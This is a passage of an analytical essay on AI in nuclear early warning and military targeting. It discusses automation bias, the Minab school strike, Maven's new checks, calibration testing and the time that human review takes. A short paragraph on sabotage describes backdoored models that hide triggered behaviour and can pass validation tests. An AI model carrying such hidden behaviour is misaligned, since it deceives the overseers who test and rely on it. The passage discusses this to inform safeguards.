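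The evidence includes reported trials of software that predicts attacks, including a tool that contractors built with US special forces to anticipate Taliban attacks. The Taliban attacked often, so the tool had many examples to learn from and its makers could soon see whether a prediction was right. A government trying to predict whether a nuclear-armed rival will strike has neither advantage.

Erskine and Miller worry most that leaders will mistake fluent text for reasoned judgement. A minister who thinks that a language model has weighed the evidence may defer to it or hold it responsible for the outcome. The experiments on deference support this only in part. A humanoid robot swayed Holbrook's participants only slightly more than a text box did, so looking human may matter less than Erskine and Miller's argument implies. The experiment did not test whether fluent reasons make people defer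 more, and a national leader would probably read such reasons rather than face a robot.

According to a policy brief from CSET, leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but AI adds a new uncertainty about whether the software is working. The brief describes three ways this could make a conflict worse. An operation that uses AI, or attacks an opponent's AI, could fail in a way nobody foresaw. A badly trained or insecure system could feed leaders false information. And a government that found its systems compromised might strike first, because it no longer trusted them to warn of an attack or survive one.

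If a government discovered intruders in its warning network, its officers would have to wonder whether a lack of alerts meant that no attack was coming, even if the intruders had changed nothing and the software had made no errors. CSET recommends using AI for narrow questions and leaving the interpretation of an adversary's intentions to people. That division is sensible but hard to maintain, because people infer intentions from answers to narrow questions. RYAN, for example, used lists of narrow signs to judge whether an adversary was preparing to attack.

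### Telling leaders how uncertain the evidence is

British intelligence assessments attach fixed probability ranges to certain phrases. "Highly likely" means 80% to 90%, for example, and "remote chance" means 5% or less. These ranges prevent much confusion, but they suit common events better than rare catastrophes. In quiet times, a satellite alarm could raise the chance of attack a thousandfold and the chance would still be "remote".

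AI makes the wording harder because a single percentage can hide several doubts. A model may give a missile launch a 90% score, but analysts may doubt that the score is calibrated for winter cloud or that the launch is part of an attack. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, studied how to present such doubts to senior officials. It judged AI a valuable tool for intelligence analysis that can also add to the uncertainty in intelligence work. It recommended giving technical information in layers, with a plain account for officials and the detail for specialists, and offering short expert briefings before meetings where an important decision depends on AI.

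Such briefings could help a cabinet that has days to decide whether a neighbour is mobilising, but they would not fit into the eight minutes of 1979. For a decision that quick, a leader needs to learn the system's weaknesses beforehand, and the person on the telephone needs to convey them in a sentence or two. Saying "The satellites report 200 missiles, but radars that should have seen them by now have found nothing" takes little longer than saying "200 missiles are coming" and is far more useful.

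### What is known about AI in nuclear warning

Governments have said more about AI's role in nuclear launch decisions than about its role in nuclear warning. As US secretary of state, Antony Blinken said that AI should not make decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while people kept the authority to make them. In January 2026 Erskine and Miller described an "emerging reality of an AI-nuclear weapons nexus".

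None of these statements shows whether a trained model helps classify launches in any country's warning system. Much of the relevant information is secret, so the absence of public examples is weak evidence that there are none. The promises also mostly do not cover warning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that people already base nuclear decisions on information that computers have processed, and that a president who alone can order a launch may still act on a false picture.

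### How better warning could prevent a war

Better warning can also make war less likely. Radars could give Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes' notice of an American missile attack, and the satellites that raised the false alarm in Petrov's bunker were meant to extend that to 30. Extra minutes give a duty officer time to get data from a second sensor and to call someone who can see the original data. Earlier warning from intelligence can give governments days to talk, or to move forces out of danger instead of using them.

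AI could also help expose false alarms. According to Forden and colleagues, by 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of records of natural events that can resemble launches. A classifier could learn from such records. A program could have calculated in advance when the sun would line up with Malmstrom. Another could have detected in 1980 that NORAD's outgoing messages did not match the data going into them, though ordinary error checking can do that, and NORAD installed it after the alarms. For these tasks, a model needs examples of false alarms, which are plentiful, rather than of real attacks. However, it could also learn to dismiss a real attack that resembles a false alarm.

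Whether longer warning makes leaders safer depends on what they plan to do with it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when the United States added to its war plans the option of launching missiles while an attack was still on its way. That option requires a president to decide based on early warning, before the first warhead lands and proves the alarm true. A country that relies on forces able to survive an attack, such as submarines at sea, can use those minutes to check the evidence and still retaliate if the attack turns out to be real.

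## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Extra time to check a warning or a target helps only if the check is suited to the fault. A second analyst who reads the same outdated record will probably make the same mistake as the first, and a fresh satellite image won't correct a model's inflated confidence score. The table lists the main remedies and the faults they address. Armed forces have adopted some of these remedies but have published almost nothing about how well they work.

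| Fault | Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An old record looks current | Show its age, then flag or block it | Alerts existed before the Minab strike, but commanders reportedly set them aside |
| One report counts several times | Attach the original report's number to every copy | Link 16 has a related rule for tracks |
| A model meets unfamiliar conditions | Test it there and limit its use | NGA accredits some models, and limits set by commanders are a proposal |
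| A person accepts wrong advice | Record her judgement before she sees the advice | Civilian experiments gave partly favourable results |
| A person misses what the machine did not flag | Teach her about automation bias | Failed in one experiment with students |
| A target file contradicts itself | Have software check it again | In Maven since the Minab strike, with no published results |
| Nobody looks for civilians | Have specialists review the target | Routine for some years, then mostly cut |
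| Nobody knows what part AI played | Keep logs and incident records | Proposed |

### Records that show their age and origin

Systems can easily show a date beside every target, but it has to be the date of the evidence. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry. A "last reviewed" date would have made the information in that entry look more current than it was.

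An expiry rule requires somebody to choose how many wrong entries are tolerable. At the 3% yearly rate of change assumed earlier, a headquarters that wanted no more than about 5% of entries wrong in any age group would have to recheck every site within 20 months. It could then flag an expired record or block it. A commander can ignore a flag, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike. A block that only a named senior officer can lift takes more effort to override and records who lifted it. A protected site such as a hospital, however, should stay on the no-strike list after its entry expires, until somebody establishes that the site has changed.

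Linking the databases would have shown the analyst's 2019 note about the school to the people who developed the target. It would also let the same report reach the same screen by more routes, so each report needs a permanent number that stays with it. If three messages carry the number of one intercept, the software can count the intercept once. The number need not reveal the source, so even an ally without access to the intercept could recognise the duplicate. A language model's summary of ten reports would have to include all ten numbers. The method still fails when two agencies write separate reports based on the same informant, because each report gets its own number.

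### Testing a model where it will be used

Checking calibration takes a modest amount of work. Staff collect images from the place and season in which they will use the model, and people who know the right answers mark its boxes right or wrong. Suppose 200 boxes have scores near 0.9. If about 180 are right, the score is reliable in those conditions. If only 120 are right, staff should treat a score of 0.9 as a 60% chance of being right. When the true rate is 90%, the rate measured on 200 boxes will rarely be off by more than about four percentage points. A test of just 20 boxes would have exposed the overconfident Air Force model described earlier, which would have got about 5 right instead of 18.

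Testing a model in the desert shows little about how it will perform in snow, so test results should determine where staff may use it. CSET proposes that commanders decide when, where and in what context a unit may use decision-support software, and prepare staff to change its settings as conditions and acceptable risk change. It also recommends that units repeat certification and share performance data with testing specialists. A single certification would soon be out of date because a supplier may retrain a model overnight, as one did for Ukraine.

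Daniels recommends testing against battlefield conditions that the model never saw in training, including lost connections. He also wants suppliers to respond faster to the troops who use their tools. These aims partly conflict, because every update that fixes faults also makes the last test less relevant.

Sabotage is harder to test for. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that behave normally until a particular condition triggers hidden behaviour, and cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive attempts to expose it. A sabotaged model could pass the 200-box test if none of the images contained its trigger.

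### Getting people to look at the evidence

The best evidence about changing how people use advice comes from civilian experiments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people a task about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An army that chooses software by staff preference may therefore choose a version that leads to more over-reliance.

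Recording a judgement first can also make people reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to enter a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's advice does not stop people from deferring to it. In the aircraft surveys and the simulated drone strikes, everyone answered before receiving advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. Those studies had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first reduced the problem. A recorded first answer does let an investigator see when the advice changed somebody's mind. For a fixed target, an analyst could write down what the current image shows before the software displays the label "naval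 facility".

Explaining an AI's recommendations can make people more likely to accept wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested people on three sets of tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the Israeli study of targeting software, explanations also weakened participants' aversion to the advice, which is useful if the advice is sound but would also make them more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

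An explanation gives an analyst reasons to agree with a conclusion, but she may need to see the underlying evidence to find a reason to disagree. For example, she may read that a building is a naval facility because of its location and past records, while a current image of the building may suggest otherwise. Software can require her to open the image before she approves the target, but it can't make her study it.

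Rosen and Anderson-Samways want AI systems to keep readable records of their reasoning, and say these records must be faithful, meaning they reflect how the system actually reached its output. Such records could help an inquiry even if reading them during an operation made officers trust the system too much.

Evidence for training is mixed. In Skitka's study, teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice from an automated aid) but not omission errors (missing problems the aid had not flagged). CSET recommends examinations and formal qualifications for people who use the software in lethal operations. An examination would be more informative if it included problems the software had not flagged, since teaching did not help students catch these.

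Airport security services test screeners during ordinary work with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A targeting headquarters could similarly insert files with known errors and measure how many its reviewers catch. Planted files could be mistaken for real ones, as test data was when it reached live screens at NORAD in 1979 and caused a false alarm, so they would need a barrier that kept them from ever reaching a weapon.

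### Software that checks the file again

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

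The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites a person familiar with the work who said the function had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Without the number of false flags and missed errors, nobody can tell whether the function catches most bad targets or only a few obvious ones.

A program should be good at finding contradictions between sources that people seldom read together. If a database entry reads "barracks" and a recent image shows a football pitch and play markings, the program can flag the mismatch, and it can check every file this way without fatigue. It will miss the error if every source it reads repeats the old classification.

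Suppose human reviewers miss 20% of wrong targets, the software misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss 6%. Now suppose that for half of the wrong targets, no source in Maven contains any sign of the error. The reviewers and the software would both miss all of those and 6% of the rest, or 53% overall. Another program reading the same records would reduce the 6% but not the 50%. Reducing the 50% would require new information, such as a fresh image or a local business listing.

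An opponent could plant false public information, for example by advertising a barracks as a kindergarten, so a mismatch should prompt a person to check the site rather than automatically remove it from the target list. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven doesn't remove targets itself.

Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst might drop a school from today's list because of a flag, but the wrong entry would remain in the database for the next planner to find. The safeguard is incomplete until someone is responsible for sending each correction to the database and confirming that it arrived. Responsibility is also unclear because Palantir says it isn't responsible for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, but its software now has a function for doing so. Staff who already expected Maven to catch old data now have more reason to expect it.

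### Officers, logs and the power to stop

CSET wants each unit to have a responsible-AI officer, who would explain the software's limits, report mishaps to a higher authority and record both software flaws and users' mistakes. It models this proposal on the armed services' existing accident-reporting systems. The officer would need enough authority to make a commander listen, since the alerts about old records apparently failed because they got too little attention.

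The records would also need more detail than some commands appear to keep. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that a senior US official publicly said AI had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. A command that doesn't know which strikes used AI can't compare the errors in those strikes with the errors in others.

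Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates the target or recommends lethal force. They also propose purchasing standards for reliability and mandatory legal reviews of the software. Naming one person makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else checked. But the pilots in Mosier's experiment did not perform significantly better when researchers held them accountable, so that person will also need time and access to the evidence.

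The most substantial American safeguard was the Pentagon's teams of civilian-harm specialists, which the Biden administration expanded after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. According to the Los Angeles Times, the teams' reviews mapped the civilian surroundings, assessed who was present and developed less dangerous ways to strike. These reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so the Pentagon could cut the staff and leave those who remained out of the planning. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that this reversal has contributed to more civilian casualties. The timing is consistent with their argument, although the number of strikes also rose.

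The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause could apply only to strikes that rely on one type of record, not to the whole war. After Minab, for example, Central Command could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose records were more than a few years old. That would have protected people near other such sites during the months an inquiry can take.

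Pfaff proposes a broader test of whether the people, software and data together fit the environment in which they operate. He divides fit into representation (whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand), inference (whether it helps staff form plausible explanations) and adaptation (whether feedback improves their decisions). He argues that past accuracy is a poor basis for trusting a plan or a forecast, because nobody can confirm either in advance. A system with a good record can also make its users less careful.

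In the Minab case, this test would examine more than whether Maven processed its inputs correctly. The display showed a school as a naval site, and the analyst's 2019 observation never improved the database. Pfaff's framework therefore identifies a failure that a test of the software alone could miss. However, "fit" is harder to score than accuracy, so a supplier and a customer may disagree about whether a system has passed. His call for "cognitive resonance" between users and machine output also needs care, since output can feel right to an officer merely because it agrees with her.

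### International commitments and American law

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can mitigate the risk of automation bias. It covers decision support, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. But it isn't legally binding, and training has only partly reduced automation bias in experiments.

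The UN talks in Geneva concern a narrower group of systems. Banner and Backbone quotes the UN's description of a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An officer who approves Maven's recommendations without reading them still intervenes, so that definition does not cover her automation bias.

The latest talks ended on 21 November 2026. More than 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus, and Russia's objections blocked a mandate to negotiate one. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. According to Banner and Backbone, the 128 parties settled for more talks, aiming to agree by 2028 on a text that might not be legally binding.

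Section 1533 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework is ready. The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but a committee's approval has no legal force by itself. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that use AI.

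### The time that checks take

Commanders have a serious objection to many of these measures, because checks take time that an enemy can use to kill people. This is why the planners of the Iran campaign were in a hurry.

An example with invented figures shows when the objection holds. Suppose that checking a suspected missile launcher takes an hour, during which it has a 10% chance of firing a missile that kills 20 people. The delay loses two lives on average. If 5% of such "launchers" are really buses with 30 people aboard, and the check catches four-fifths of those errors, it saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses. A ten-minute check that catches half of the errors saves 0.75 lives and loses about 0.33, so it is better than either the long check or no check. If the target is a barracks that has stood in the same place for years, an hour's delay may do almost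 no harm, and the long check is worth doing.

A headquarters must also divide its reviewers' time among all its targets. Twenty reviewers working for 24 hours without a break have 28,800 minutes between them, which allows 28.8 minutes of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets. If each reviewer works a single eight-hour shift, that falls to 9.6 minutes per target.

The durations in this table are rough assumptions.

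| Check | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what the images show, before opening the file | 4 | 4 |
| Read the target file | 5 | 9 |
| Compare a current image with an old one | 8 | 17 |
| Search maps and listings for the site | 5 | 22 |
| Trace the main reports to their origin | 10 | 32 |
| Have a second analyst verify the target in full | 60 | 92 |

The first four checks fit into 28.8 minutes, but tracing the reports does not. Reviewers on eight-hour shifts have time for only the first two, so they would skip the image comparison that Albergotti considers necessary for noticing the change at Minab. None of the checks fits within the Maven exercise's goal of 72 seconds per decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask people to review each target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If the same 20 reviewers covered the four stages before a strike, they would have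 7.2 minutes for each stage, so one thorough review might be better than four short ones.

Software can help reviewers make better use of the 480 available hours by running the image comparison and the map search on every target. In the earlier example, the program flagged about 54 of 1,000 targets. Spending a full hour on each of those would take 54 hours and leave 27 minutes for each of the others. Reviewers should spend that time checking the unflagged targets, because the program missed one of the five civilian sites.

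If 600 of the targets have outdated records and each of those needs an hour's verification, the work doesn't fit in one day. The headquarters could spend 28.8 minutes on each of the 400 targets with current records, which takes 192 staff hours, and use the other 288 hours to verify 288 of the outdated ones. The same 20 people would need about 16 hours of the next day to verify the remaining 312. Reviewers could avoid that delay by starting earlier, since most fixed sites are in the files long before anyone orders an attack. With ten days' notice, the same team on eight-hour shifts would have 96 minutes for every target, enough for all six checks.
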